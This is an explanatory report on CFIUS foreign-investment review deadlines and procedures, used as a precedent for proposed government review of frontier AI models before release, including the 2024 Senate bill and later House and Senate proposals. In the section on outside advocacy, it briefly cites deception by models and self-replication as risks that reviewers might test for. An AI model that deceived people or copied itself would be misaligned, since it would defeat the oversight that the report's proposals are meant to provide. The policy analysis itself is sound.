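# CFIUS national security review timelines as a precedent for AI release review

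## What CFIUS is and why it is compared with AI release review

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) is a group of federal agencies that examines foreign purchases of American businesses, and some smaller foreign investments in them, for risks to national security. The Secretary of the Treasury chairs it. CFIUS can clear a deal, agree on conditions with the companies, or send the case to the President, who can prohibit the deal. Federal law gives CFIUS 45 days to review a deal and, in harder cases, another 45 days to investigate it. The President then has 15 days to decide any case that CFIUS refers.

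In December 2024 five senators introduced a bill that would have the government examine the most advanced AI models before their developers deploy them. The Office of Senator Angus King, in *King, Colleagues Introduce Bipartisan "Preserving American Dominance in AI Act"* (2024), described the evaluations as "similar to CFIUS". The federal government has since begun to examine some models before release, on a voluntary basis, under Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026. Neither arrangement depends on a foreign investor being involved, so the comparison turns on which parts of a process that Congress built to judge foreign buyers can apply to a domestic developer's product.

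### Who sits on CFIUS and what it can reach

The nine voting members of CFIUS are the heads of the Departments of the Treasury, Justice, Homeland Security, Commerce, Defense, State and Energy, the US Trade Representative and the director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy. The Director of National Intelligence and the Secretary of Labor are nonvoting members, five White House offices observe, and the Secretary of Agriculture joins for deals that involve farmland or food. Departments that try to attract investment therefore decide cases together with departments responsible for national security. The Treasury leads each case with one other agency, and the Director of National Intelligence provides a threat analysis.

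CFIUS received 347 filings in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026). Of these, 207 were notices, the full filings that start the 45-day review, and 140 were declarations, short filings that CFIUS assesses in 30 days. The number of separate deals was lower because some companies withdrew and resubmitted filings.

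CFIUS has authority only over a "covered transaction", which Congress defined in the U.S. Code, *Title 50—War and National Defense*. The oldest kind is a merger, acquisition or takeover that could give a foreign person control of a US business in any industry. Since 2018 the term has also included some purchases and leases of land at ports or near military sites, and some investments that do not give the investor control. These investments count only if the US business develops critical technologies (a legal category that Congress drew mainly from export-control lists), runs critical infrastructure, or holds sensitive personal data. The investment must also give the investor access to non-public technical information, a seat or observer's place on the board, or a say in how the company handles the technology, infrastructure or data. A deal designed to get around the law is also a covered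 transaction.

A foreign investor's ownership percentage doesn't always determine whether it controls a company, so CFIUS has to read the contracts. The regulations define control as the power to decide important matters at a company, whether or not the holder ever uses it. In the examples in the Code of Federal Regulations, *§ 800.208 Control*, a foreign fund that buys 7 percent of a company's voting shares along with the right to terminate the company's significant contracts has control. So does an investor with 9 percent and a veto over the dismissal of senior executives. An investor with 13 percent, one of seven board seats and only the standard protections for minority shareholders does not have control.

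Filing with CFIUS is voluntary for most deals, but compulsory for certain investments by foreign governments and certain deals involving critical technologies. Companies file voluntarily because a cleared deal gets "safe harbour", meaning that CFIUS will not review it again except in narrow circumstances, while a deal that nobody filed stays open to review indefinitely.

### How CFIUS judges risk

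Before CFIUS imposes a condition or refers a case to the President, it must complete a three-part analysis, which it defines on its website. *Threat* is the foreign person's intent and capability to harm US national security. *Vulnerability* is the extent to which the nature of the US business leaves national security open to harm. *Consequence* is what could reasonably follow if the foreign person exploited that vulnerability. A national security risk requires all three. A buyer with close ties to a hostile army is a threat whatever it buys, but a chain of bakeries would give it little to exploit.

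CFIUS staff issued a matrix that applies the scheme to eight common kinds of risk, including cybersecurity and physical closeness to government sites. *Risky Business* (2026), by the law firm Gibson Dunn, dates the matrix to 29 July 2026. Technology transfer is the kind of risk closest to the AI debate. The threat is a buyer who has shown the intent and ability to pass on sensitive know-how without permission. The vulnerability is that the American company owns or develops such know-how, including technology with both civilian and military uses. The consequence is that a hostile actor obtains it.

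The analysis must rest on credible evidence. CFIUS must also find that other laws, apart from the emergency economic powers statute, do not give the government adequate and appropriate means to deal with the problem. Kilcrease (2023) therefore called CFIUS a tool of last resort in *The Role of Investment Security in Addressing China's Pursuit of Defense Technologies*, her testimony to a congressional commission. She was then a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

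When CFIUS finds a risk that other laws don't address, it usually tries to resolve it by placing conditions on the transaction. In 2025 it adopted conditions for 25 notices, or 12 percent, according to the Congressional Research Service. Prohibition is rare. Presidents have blocked 11 transactions since 1990, most of them in the past decade, and two of those orders were never enforced.

### Four steps from consultation to compulsory filing

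CFIUS began without these powers. In early 1975, members of Congress were worried about investment from Arab oil states, and one Senate bill would have let the President veto any proposed foreign investment. President Ford's administration opposed such a law. *Administration Policy Re Foreign Investment in the U.S.* (Seidman, 1975), a White House memorandum to the President, instead set out a plan for a new interagency committee, without legislation or formal screening. The plan relied on foreign governments to consult Washington before they made a major direct investment. Seidman thought this would be enough because only a few countries had the money for such investments, and they had shown an interest in talking.

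The executive order *Foreign Investment in the United States*, issued on 7 May 1975, created a committee of six officials. They could review investments that might have "major implications for United States national interests", but the order gave them no power to block any. The committee met ten times between 1975 and 1980, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2020).

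In 1988, the Exon-Florio amendment to the Defense Production Act gave the President the power to block a foreign takeover if he found credible evidence that the buyer might impair national security and found no other law adequate to the problem. Japanese companies were buying American technology firms at the time, and the Los Angeles Times, in *Plans to Fortify Foreign Investment Panel Earn Praise, Scorn*, traced the amendment to CFIUS's reluctance to intervene when Fujitsu tried to buy the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor in 1987. President Reagan assigned CFIUS to examine cases.

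The main dispute over the amendment was about its scope. The first draft covered takeovers that affected "essential commerce" as well as national security. The administration objected that this would turn a security test into an economic one, and Reagan vetoed the first version of the trade bill containing it, partly for that reason. Congress dropped the phrase but never precisely defined national security, and CFIUS has interpreted the term more broadly over time.

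In 2006 Dubai Ports World, a company controlled by the government of the United Arab Emirates, sought to take over commercial operations at six American ports. CFIUS cleared the deal after the first stage of its process, without an investigation. Many members of Congress believed that a 1992 amendment required an investigation whenever a foreign government controlled the buyer, but CFIUS had interpreted the amendment as making an investigation optional. The company gave in and sold the port operations to an American owner.

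Members of Congress introduced more than 25 bills in response. The *Foreign Investment and National Security Act of 2007*, the one that became law, established the committee in statute for the first time. It also required senior officials at the member agencies to certify to Congress that a cleared deal leaves no unresolved security concern.

Congress passed the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018 (FIRRMA) in response to Chinese investment. According to Kilcrease, Chinese direct investment in the United States rose from almost nothing after the financial crisis to $27 billion in 2016. Chinese venture capital was also going into start-ups, in stakes too small to give investors control, and CFIUS had no power to review these. FIRRMA extended CFIUS's jurisdiction to those stakes and to land deals, and lengthened the review stage. It also allowed CFIUS to make some filings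 mandatory for the first time, a change from the voluntary consultation the Ford administration had chosen in 1975.

The Congressional Research Service observes that a particular deal has generally prompted each attempt to change CFIUS. Several such changes produced the process that senators now cite as a model for AI, and each was designed with foreign ownership in mind.

### What releasing a frontier model means

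A frontier model is an AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. It consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, produced by training, and the software that runs them. A developer can release a model in several ways. It can give limited access to a chosen group, such as security researchers or business customers, on agreed terms, or it can offer a hosted service, which the public uses through a website like ChatGPT or through an interface that lets other companies build the model into their products. In both cases the weights stay on machines the developer controls, so it can watch for misuse, refuse certain requests, cut off a user or withdraw the model.

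The developer can also publish the weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can then copy, run and alter the model, including by removing its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Kilcrease considered such a model "inherently impractical to control", since anyone with an internet connection can obtain it. The same model may be released in more than one of these forms, for instance to selected testers for a few weeks and then to the public. A rule that requires review "before release" therefore has to specify which release.

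Security officials want to see some models early because the abilities that make them useful can also help an attacker. A model that is good at finding software flaws can help both the people who maintain a power grid and the people who want to break into it, and advance notice gives the maintainers time to make repairs. In biology and chemistry, officials fear that a model could guide someone with little training through work that used to need a specialist, including making a weapon. Kilcrease wrote in 2023 that language models could help launch cyberattacks much faster than a human could alone, and that large models might be used to design new toxins. In 2024, the Office of Senator Angus King cited experts in government, industry and universities who believed that advanced AI could one day help make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber weapons. Models have become far more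 capable since then.

### Three differences between a deal and a release

CFIUS reviews a deal with named parties and a contract, and much of its review concerns who owns the buyer, which government the buyer answers to, and how it has behaved before. A publicly released AI model has no such buyer. It may have millions of users, and the developer knows little about most of them. Reviewers of an AI release would have to examine what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold, which is closer to testing a product than to vetting a buyer.

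An AI release review would also usually examine an American party. In the CFIUS test, threat means the intent and capability of a foreign person, and without a foreign person there is no covered transaction to review, however sensitive the technology. Kilcrease testified that CFIUS could review the Chinese ownership of the video app TikTok and the data it held on Americans, but that no law then stopped TikTok's American competitors from selling very similar data abroad. For a frontier model from an American company, the foreign person would be a possible user or thief of the model, not the company under review.

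CFIUS clears a particular transaction on particular terms, and the acquisition closes on a set date, but developers keep changing an AI model after they launch it. They release new versions, train it further, connect it to new tools and adjust its safeguards, sometimes within weeks. Other companies may also retrain the model for their own purposes. An AI release review would therefore need a rule for deciding when an altered model still counts as the one the government examined.

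## The legal timetable of a CFIUS case

The 45-day review, the 45-day investigation and the President's 15 days add up to 105 days from the date CFIUS accepts the notice, or 120 if the Treasury grants the one extension the law allows. The statute is 50 U.S.C. § 4565, and the detailed rules are in 31 C.F.R. part 800, with matching rules for land deals in part 802.

The three stages date from 1988, but in the U.S. Code (2014) the first stage, the review, lasted only 30 days, for a maximum of 90 days overall. FIRRMA raised the review to 45 days in 2018 and created the extension, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *Authority to review certain mergers, acquisitions, and takeovers*. FIRRMA also added the short declaration, deadlines for CFIUS to comment on drafts, an express power to suspend deals, and a rule that pauses the deadlines when government funding lapses.

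### From a draft to an accepted notice

Companies can show CFIUS a draft of their notice before filing it formally, and subsection (b)(1)(C)(i) of the statute gives CFIUS 10 business days to comment. Once the companies file the formal notice, CFIUS has another 10 business days to accept it or send comments. These limits apply only if the companies stipulate that their deal is a covered transaction and explain why, so companies that want to dispute CFIUS's jurisdiction lose the right to an answer within those deadlines. When CFIUS considers a filing incomplete, it must explain every material gap in writing, but the statute doesn't limit the number of rounds of comments.

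Section 800.502 of the regulations lists what a notice must contain, and companies often leave something out. Common causes of delay in CFIUS's *Filing Guidance* include missing side agreements, unclear ownership charts and missing personal details for the buyer's directors and larger individual owners. The filing fee can also take several business days to clear.

Section 800.503 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Beginning of 45-day review period*, sets when the review starts. The Staff Chairperson, the Treasury official who coordinates cases, must first find the notice complete, confirm that the Treasury has received or waived the fee, and send the notice to every member agency. The Chairperson accepts the notice on the next business day, which is the first day of the review. CFIUS then tells the companies in writing when the review started and the latest date it can end.

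The government therefore starts its own review period by deciding when a filing is complete enough. A law that gave officials 45 days to review an AI model would need a similar definition of a complete filing, covering test results and documents, or the 45 days would have no fixed starting point.

### The 45-day review

Subsection (b)(1)(F) of the statute gives CFIUS 45 calendar days for the review. If the 45th day is not a business day, the review can run to the next business day.

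Under subsection (b)(4)(C), the Director of National Intelligence must deliver an analysis of the threat no later than 30 days after CFIUS accepts the notice, which leaves the agencies about 15 days to use it before the review ends. Before FIRRMA, the deadline was day 20 of a 30-day review, which left them about 10 days. The Director can start the analysis before CFIUS accepts the notice and can add to it later. For land deals, and for foreign parties the Director has already analysed in the past 12 months, the Director can provide a shorter set of basic threat information instead.

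The companies have deadlines too. Section 800.504 gives them three business days to answer a follow-up question, unless they ask in writing for more time and the Staff Chairperson agrees in writing. They can also send new information on their own initiative, including a proposal to restructure the deal. Shortly before the end of the review or investigation, CFIUS asks them for a final certification of what they have filed. CFIUS cannot conclude the case without this certification, and its *Submission Instructions* list failure to provide it by day 45 as a ground for rejecting the notice.

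CFIUS can also reject a notice if the companies answer questions late, if the deal changes materially, or if new facts contradict what the companies filed. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Deferral, rejection, or disposition of certain voluntary notices* gives an example. A foreign company notifies CFIUS that it is buying an American company, and describes a second foreign company as a passive investor. During the review, CFIUS learns that the investor can appoint two of the American company's directors. CFIUS may reject the notice without finishing the review, and the companies must file again if they still want clearance.

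The rule on material changes would be hard to carry over to AI models, which developers may keep altering during a 45-day review.

### What leads to an investigation

If CFIUS resolves the case during the review, it informs the companies in writing and the case ends. Subsection (b)(2)(B) requires an investigation in four situations:

- The review finds that the deal threatens to impair national security and nobody has yet dealt with the risk.
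- A foreign government would control the American business.
- A foreign person would control critical infrastructure, CFIUS finds that this could impair national security, and the companies' assurances have not removed the problem.
- The lead agency recommends an investigation and CFIUS agrees.

CFIUS must normally investigate deals involving foreign governments or critical infrastructure, but it can skip the investigation if the Treasury Secretary and the head of the lead agency jointly determine that the deal will not impair national security. They can delegate that decision only to their deputies. The law is this specific about who decides because of the Dubai Ports World dispute, which was over whether CFIUS could skip an investigation. The 2007 statute kept that option but made senior officials responsible for using it.

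Section 800.507 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Commencement of investigation* (2020), requires any investigation to begin by the end of the review and the Treasury to promptly inform the companies in writing. CFIUS then has another 45 days, with the same allowance for weekends and holidays.

The Treasury Secretary or Deputy Secretary can extend an investigation once, by 15 days, if the head or deputy head of the lead agency requests it in writing. By law, they can do this only in "extraordinary circumstances", which section 800.508 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2020) defines as a force majeure event (something beyond the parties' control) or a need to protect national security. Since every CFIUS investigation concerns national security, this definition excludes very little. The extension is limited mainly by the rank of the officials who must approve it and by the rule that they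 can use it only once.

### The President's 15 days

CFIUS refers a case to the President when conditions have not resolved the risk. Of the covered transactions that companies filed as notices between 2022 and 2024, CFIUS referred 0.3 percent and cleared 95 percent. Companies withdrew and abandoned 5 percent.

Since FIRRMA, subsection (l)(2) has allowed CFIUS to refer a case to the President at any point in the review or investigation, so a referral can come before day 90. The President must announce a decision within 15 days of the referral or of the end of the investigation, whichever comes first.

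The President can suspend or prohibit a deal that threatens to impair national security, and can have the Attorney General ask a court to make the buyer sell what it has already bought. Before acting, the President must make two findings under subsection (d)(4) of the U.S. Code (2018):

1. There is credible evidence that leads the President to believe that the foreign person "might take action that threatens to impair the national security".
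2. Other laws, apart from the emergency economic powers statute, do not in the President's judgment provide adequate and appropriate authority to protect national security in the case.

The word "might" makes the first finding fairly easy to reach. The President does not have to conclude that harm is likely or that the buyer has done anything wrong. FIRRMA also widened the finding from a foreign interest "exercising control" to any foreign person who would acquire an interest through the deal. The President must consider a list of factors as appropriate, including domestic production for defence, critical infrastructure and American technological leadership. Courts cannot review the President's findings.

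For an American developer releasing its own model, Congress would have to write a new first finding and decide whose possible conduct it concerns.

### A worked example

Suppose a European manufacturer agrees to buy an American maker of navigation sensors. The companies stipulate that the deal is a covered transaction, CFIUS uses all the time the rules allow, and government funding does not lapse. The dates below follow from those rules.

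| Date | Event | How the date follows |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 24 August 2026 | The companies send a draft notice | |
| Tuesday 8 September | Last day for CFIUS to comment | 10 business days, leaving out Labor Day on 7 September |
| Monday 14 September | The companies file the formal notice | |
| Friday 25 September | The Staff Chairperson finds the notice complete, confirms the fee and circulates the notice | |
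| Monday 28 September | CFIUS accepts the notice and the review begins | Next business day, and the last of the 10 business days for a response |
| Wednesday 28 October | Last day for the threat analysis | 30 days after acceptance |
| Thursday 12 November | Last day of the review | Day 45 is Wednesday 11 November, Veterans Day |
| Monday 28 December | Last day of the investigation | Day 45 falls on a weekend |
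| Tuesday 12 January 2027 | Last day for the President to announce a decision | 15 days after the investigation ends |

The President's deadline is day 107, counting the date of acceptance as day 1, because the holiday and the weekend each added a day to the usual 105. If the Treasury extended the investigation by 15 days from 28 December, the investigation would end on 12 January and the President would have until 27 January.

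Holidays affect the companies' shorter deadlines more. If CFIUS sent them a question on Friday 9 October, their three business days to answer would end on Thursday 15 October, because Monday 12 October is Columbus Day.

### Suspension and safe harbour

Filing a notice does not stop companies from completing their deal, but CFIUS can suspend a proposed or pending deal under subsection (l)(1) if it may pose a risk to national security. CFIUS must first complete the same three-part risk analysis required before it imposes conditions. The suspension can last as long as the review or investigation. The subsection doesn't mention the President's 15 days, although the President has a separate power to suspend a deal.

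CFIUS cannot suspend a completed deal, but it can impose temporary conditions under subsection (l)(3) until it or the President finishes with the case. A condition might limit the buyer's access to sensitive technology.

Most companies have a good reason to wait for safe harbour even without a suspension. It prevents outcomes such as a forced sale, as Heifetz and Grotto note in *CFIUS and America First Investment*. Safe harbour begins when CFIUS informs the companies in writing that it has concluded all action, or when the President announces a decision not to act. A missed deadline does not grant safe harbour, because the statute does not treat silence as clearance.

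Under subsection (b)(1)(D), CFIUS can reopen a cleared case on two grounds. The first is that a party gave it false or misleading material information, or left out material information. The second is that a party materially breached a mitigation agreement or condition. For a breach, the agency monitoring the agreement must certify that the breach was material, and CFIUS must find that it has no other adequate remedy. Until 2018, the breach also had to be intentional.

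An AI law that prohibited release until the government finished its review would therefore be stricter than the CFIUS timetable is for most deals. CFIUS has to decide to stop a particular deal. Otherwise, it relies on companies to wait because they want safe harbour.

### The 30-day declaration

A declaration generally runs to no more than five pages and carries no filing fee. The companies normally have two business days to answer questions, instead of three. Subsection (b)(1)(C)(v) allows four outcomes. The shares below, which CFIUS published, show how often each one occurred for declarations from 2022 to 2024.

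| Outcome | Share of declarations | What it means for the companies |
|---|---|---|
| CFIUS concludes all action | 70 percent | The deal is clear and has safe harbour |
| CFIUS requests a full notice | 23 percent | The companies must prepare a longer filing, which gets its own 45-day review |
| CFIUS cannot conclude action on the declaration | 7 percent | The deal has neither clearance nor an objection, and the companies may file a notice |
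| CFIUS starts a review itself | 0 percent | A 45-day review begins without a notice from the companies |

A declaration saves time if CFIUS clears the deal, but can add time if it doesn't. Companies that must file a notice afterwards could spend 30 days on the declaration and another 105 on the notice (120 with the extension), plus the time to prepare the longer filing. CFIUS suggests declarations for deals that are less likely to raise national security concerns, so the 70 percent clearance rate partly reflects which deals companies choose to file this way.

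### When government funding lapses

Under subsection (b)(8), every CFIUS deadline stops when Congress fails to fund the government and resumes when funding returns. Lawyers call this tolling. Section 800.604 of the regulations applies it to both notices and declarations, as the law firm HSF Kramer noted in *Current funding lapse injects timing uncertainty to acquisitions/investments subject to CFIUS jurisdiction* (2025). If CFIUS had used 16 days of a 45-day review when funding lapsed, it would have 29 days left when funding returned.

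The CFIUS review clock stopped when the government shut down on 1 October 2025. It had been stopped for 30 days when *CFIUS backup means higher fees, opportunity costs for foreign investment* (Eichelberger, 2025) reported on the growing backlog on 30 October. Some companies were considering completing their deals without clearance. They could do so unless CFIUS suspended the deal, but they would give up the protection they had filed to get.

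CFIUS kept working during the shutdown. The Treasury's shutdown plan provided for its CFIUS work to continue as appropriate, according to the law firm Freshfields. But one respondent to a survey in Foreign Investment Watch's *Impact of the shutdown* complained that CFIUS was processing cases without clearing any. Of those who answered, 54.6 percent called their delays significant and 36.1 percent called them moderate. The survey recorded impressions, so it doesn't show how many days the shutdown added to a typical case.

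Freshfields warned that only the committee's deadlines stop during a lapse, so companies still had to answer questions on time while CFIUS had no deadline for its decision.

Another funding lapse, from 14 February to 30 April 2026, stopped CFIUS deadlines even though it affected the Department of Homeland Security, only one of the nine voting members. CFIUS continued to analyse cases it had already accepted but took no new filings, according to the law firm Freshfields. When funding returned, CFIUS confirmed new deadlines for pending cases, and Freshfields expected the backlog to take several months to clear. If several agencies shared an AI review under the same rule, it could stall whenever one of them lost its funding.

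Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, expected that CFIUS might stagger its acceptance of filings after the clock restarted, to avoid starting too many cases at once. The regulations require CFIUS to inspect a declaration "promptly", which leaves some room for delay. The firm thought mandatory filings and deals with urgent financing deadlines would probably come first.

These pauses also affect how CFIUS reports its speed. According to HSF Kramer's *Observations on the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026), CFIUS cleared about 67 percent of covered transactions in 2025 within the 30-day assessment or the 45-day review. That figure excludes paused days, so a company could wait more than two months for a decision that CFIUS counted as made within 45 days.

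## The case for reviewing AI releases on the CFIUS model

The five senators who likened their 2024 bill to CFIUS wanted the government to catch a dangerous AI model before its developer released it, and they wanted American developers to stay ahead of foreign rivals. Both aims appear in their announcement, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* (Office of Senator Maggie Hassan).

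Congress wanted the President to be able to stop a dangerous foreign takeover without scaring away other investors, and CFIUS was the compromise. AI releases pose a similar problem, and the case for reviewing them on the same model rests largely on the limits that model places on the government.

### Limits that a developer could accept

CFIUS works to fixed deadlines, and the 2024 bill proposes a single 90-day window, so a developer would know how long it might have to wait. It could run its own tests during those weeks and give customers a release date. Without a deadline, an official could keep a product off the market indefinitely without ever having to justify a ban.

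Narrow grounds for review also protect the developer. The takeover law covers only national security, though Congress left that term undefined. The 2024 bill is narrower because it would let officials require tests only for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. They could not use the required tests to examine the political opinions a model's answers express or the model's effect on jobs.

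Government reviewers can also know things that private testers can't. To judge whether a model gives useful help with a nuclear weapon, a tester has to know the right answer, which may be classified. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, argued in November 2026 that outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. CFIUS already uses classified material when it assesses threats.

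Developers would have to show reviewers trade secrets, possibly including a model's weights. The CFIUS statute exempts companies' filings from public-records requests and, with limited exceptions, forbids officials from publishing them. The 2024 bill would require a new office to set up procedures for protecting proprietary and sensitive information, but it doesn't specify those procedures.

Finally, CFIUS has cleared 95 percent of notified deals in recent years, some of them with conditions. Officials can evidently have the power to stop deals and, over decades, use it sparingly. The figure is weaker evidence about AI, because most CFIUS cases are ordinary acquisitions, while an AI law would cover only the most capable models, which are also the most likely to be dangerous.

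### How the 2024 Senate bill would work

The U.S. Senate bill *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* would create an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Department of Commerce. A Senate-confirmed Under Secretary with national security experience would run it. Eight named agencies, including the National Security Agency and the National Nuclear Security Administration, would each lend the office at least one employee for a year or more. The bill authorises $50 million for the work.

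The process starts with what the sponsors called a "take-home test", which the government designs and the developer runs. It must measure how much a model raises the five listed risks above a baseline, which the bill defines as a person's ability to create such a threat without access to a covered frontier model.

If a chemistry student with a search engine can already work out one step in making a nerve agent, a model that explains the same step adds little risk. It adds much more if it guides the student through the steps where amateurs usually fail. The baseline for this comparison excludes every model the bill covers, so a developer could not defend its model by pointing out that a rival already sells one just as capable.

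The Under Secretary would also write standard rubrics for judging the results. CFIUS has no comparable test, so companies can't check how their deal would score before they file a notice.

A developer that wants to deploy a covered model must run the test, notify the Under Secretary in writing and submit its findings. "Deploy" means to release, sell or otherwise provide access to the model "outside the custody of the developer", and the definition explicitly includes publishing an open-source model. It is less clear whether the definition covers hosted services, because a developer that sells access over the internet keeps the model on machines it controls.

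The Under Secretary can then choose whether to open a review. In a review, the Under Secretary applies the rubrics to the test results and decides whether the developer has done enough to reduce the five risks. The Under Secretary can demand more material during the review. The review must end within 90 days of the Under Secretary accepting the notice, and the developer must receive the result within five days of its end.

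If the Under Secretary finds that the model poses "insufficiently mitigated" national security risks of the five listed kinds, they can prohibit its deployment, but only if they notify the developer within the same five days. They must also explain the decision, and can add technical feedback to help the developer fix the model.

The developer can ask for a second review, which the Under Secretary must prioritize and finish within 90 days. It can also appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, who has 90 days to confirm or change the decision. A developer that failed both reviews and then lost an appeal could wait 280 days for a final answer, even if it made each request immediately. That is much longer than the 120-day maximum for a CFIUS case without pauses, but a company whose deal the President blocks has no comparable appeal.

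Anyone who knowingly deploys a prohibited model could go to prison for up to 10 years. For other violations, such as skipping the test, the Under Secretary could fine a company up to $1 million a day.

The sponsors introduced the bill on 19 December 2024, about two weeks before that Congress ended, and it lapsed without a vote. Senator Mitt Romney, its lead sponsor, was about to retire and had said he hoped it would be "a starting point for discussion".

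### The missing presumption of approval

According to the sponsors' summary, which Senator Angus King's office also published, the bill would "ensure a presumption of approval to prevent unnecessary roadblocks to deployment". But the bill contains no such presumption, and nothing in it tells the Under Secretary to resolve doubts in the developer's favour. The reviewer has to decide whether the developer "has sufficiently mitigated" the risks, which seems to leave the developer to prove its case.

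The bill makes release the default in one respect. It expressly bans deployment only for models that the Under Secretary has already prohibited. A developer that has run the test and sent its notice could release the model during the review without breaking an express rule, although later regulations might add one. Most companies with a case before CFIUS can likewise close their deals during the review.

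This default helps a developer only when officials do nothing, but a presumption of approval would matter most when an official has doubts and acts on them. To keep the sponsors' promise, Congress could require the Under Secretary to allow deployment unless credible evidence, already the standard in the CFIUS statute, shows a serious risk.

### The argument from predictability

A developer can argue less convincingly now than in 2024 that having no review at all is the most predictable arrangement. The government now examines some models under a framework it has not published, and in June 2026 it issued an order against the AI developer Anthropic. LawAI, a legal research group, objected that officials had denied the company due process and relied on powers that were legally doubtful and not written for frontier AI. It wanted Congress to pass a remedy quickly.

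If officials will intervene anyway when a model alarms them, a developer may prefer an intervention that follows rules. A statute would specify what the developer must file, which risks count, who decides, how long the decision can take and where to appeal. Investors and customers would also benefit from knowing this. Even a developer that thinks the risks are exaggerated could accept this argument, because it depends only on how the government is likely to behave.

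The argument works only if the statute replaces improvised intervention. The 2024 bill would not stop the government from using other powers against a model that had passed review, and it has no equivalent of the safe harbour that CFIUS clearance provides. Developers also might not know when the 90-day review would start, since the Under Secretary decides when to accept the notice.

Predictability is therefore a good argument for a review law with a safe harbour, but a weaker one for the senators' bill. A safe harbour for AI would be harder to write than CFIUS's, because it would have to state how much a developer could change a model before losing the protection.

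### The American AI Security Act

Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act in the House on 10 November 2026. MeriTalk reported that the bill would have the Commerce Department write regulations for covered models with the Defense Department, the NSA and other officials. Developers would give the NSA access to each covered model, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans.

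The NSA would examine whether the model could enable serious cyber threats or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days, with a possible extension. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* described the extension as a single further 30 days. The developer could generally deploy the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations. If the government did not finish the required process in time, the developer could deploy anyway.

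The structure resembles that of CFIUS. A company brings its plans to the government, and security officials review them over a first period and sometimes a second. They can ask for changes as a condition of going ahead, much as CFIUS does in a mitigation agreement. Gottheimer similarly said in CBS News' *N.J. Rep. Josh Gottheimer calls for artificial intelligence guardrails with bipartisan bill* that the government should test new models and say "This is OK" or "Make these changes". But his reported remarks don't mention CFIUS, and the resemblance alone doesn't show that he and Lawler drew on it.

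The bill also covers changes made to a model after review, a problem that CFIUS doesn't have. A developer would have to return to the NSA before deploying a model it had substantially modified. The 2024 bill has no rule on when an altered model needs a new notice.

The House bill would make compulsory what Executive Order 14409 left voluntary. The order provides for a framework under which developers can give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. It states that the framework does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. Gottheimer argues that voluntary testing cannot replace national security oversight because a developer with a dangerous model might decline to take part.

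The House bill's rule on missed deadlines addresses the fear that officials will delay a case. Unlike CFIUS, which never clears a deal by failing to respond, the NSA would lose its chance to hold a model back if it missed the deadline, which gives it a strong reason to finish on time. But if the NSA were short of staff or the model were unusually hard to test, a dangerous model could be released before anyone had finished examining it, putting the public at risk.

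### Support for compulsory screening outside Congress

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, wrote to President Trump on 11 May 2026, three weeks before he signed the order. Its president, Brad Carson, welcomed reports that the administration planned to screen frontier models before release. He argued that Claude Mythos, a new Anthropic model, had made the existing voluntary system inadequate, and called for "structured pre-deployment assurance" that the government could enforce.

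Carson suggested steps the administration could take without waiting for Congress. It could award federal contracts only to developers that had completed an evaluation and received approval for release. It could also require reports on cyber and weapons risks under the Defense Production Act, the law that CFIUS's powers grew out of. But he thought any executive order would be fragile because the next president could reverse it, so he urged Trump to work with Congress on a statute and an enforcement office in the Commerce Department.

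Carson's letter doesn't mention CFIUS, and parts of it go beyond the CFIUS model. He wanted the government to publish its testing methods and findings, except for trade secrets and material that could endanger the public. He also proposed that reviewers step aside when their agency is in a lawsuit or contract dispute with the developer. That safeguard matters more for AI than for most takeovers, because a department could be both a developer's customer and its reviewer.

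Carson was open to more grounds for review than the senators were. He asked the administration to consider adding risks such as deception by models, self-replication and influence operations. Each addition might catch a real danger but would also weaken the assurance that reviewers will keep to a short list. He conceded that review before release would not be enough, because unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos, and such incidents can happen whether or not a developer has released the model.

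Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, chose a milder design in July 2026. His draft, the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), would require developers to give the NSA access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. Critical infrastructure operators could use a secure site to test how the model affected their systems. The NSA would then offer voluntary guidance. Fines would start at $100,000 a day, but the testing provisions give no agency the power to prohibit a release.

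Warner's draft suggests that the government could warn the operators of power grids and hospitals about a new model without a full CFIUS-style process. The government needs the power to refuse a release for the rarer case in which a warning and a few weeks of repairs would not be enough. The draft also offers a way around Gottheimer's objection to outside testers, because the Commerce Secretary would sponsor Top Secret clearances for every member of a new AI risk board, including independent experts and experts from AI companies.

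### Prospects in the Congress that meets in January 2027

The American AI Security Act went to the House Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first, so its sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it. Gottheimer will then be in the majority. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports Democratic majorities after the midterm elections of 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House.

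Voters also gave the new Congress a reason to act. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The law firm sees bipartisan interest in several kinds of AI bill, but thinks divided government makes their scope and timing uncertain.

President Trump is the largest obstacle to a review bill. In September 2026, he dismissed calls from the heads of leading AI companies to slow development and called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). If he vetoed a review bill and every member voted, supporters would need 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate to override him. Given the margins above, they would need up to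 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Even without a veto, Democrats would need four Republican votes to overcome a Senate filibuster.

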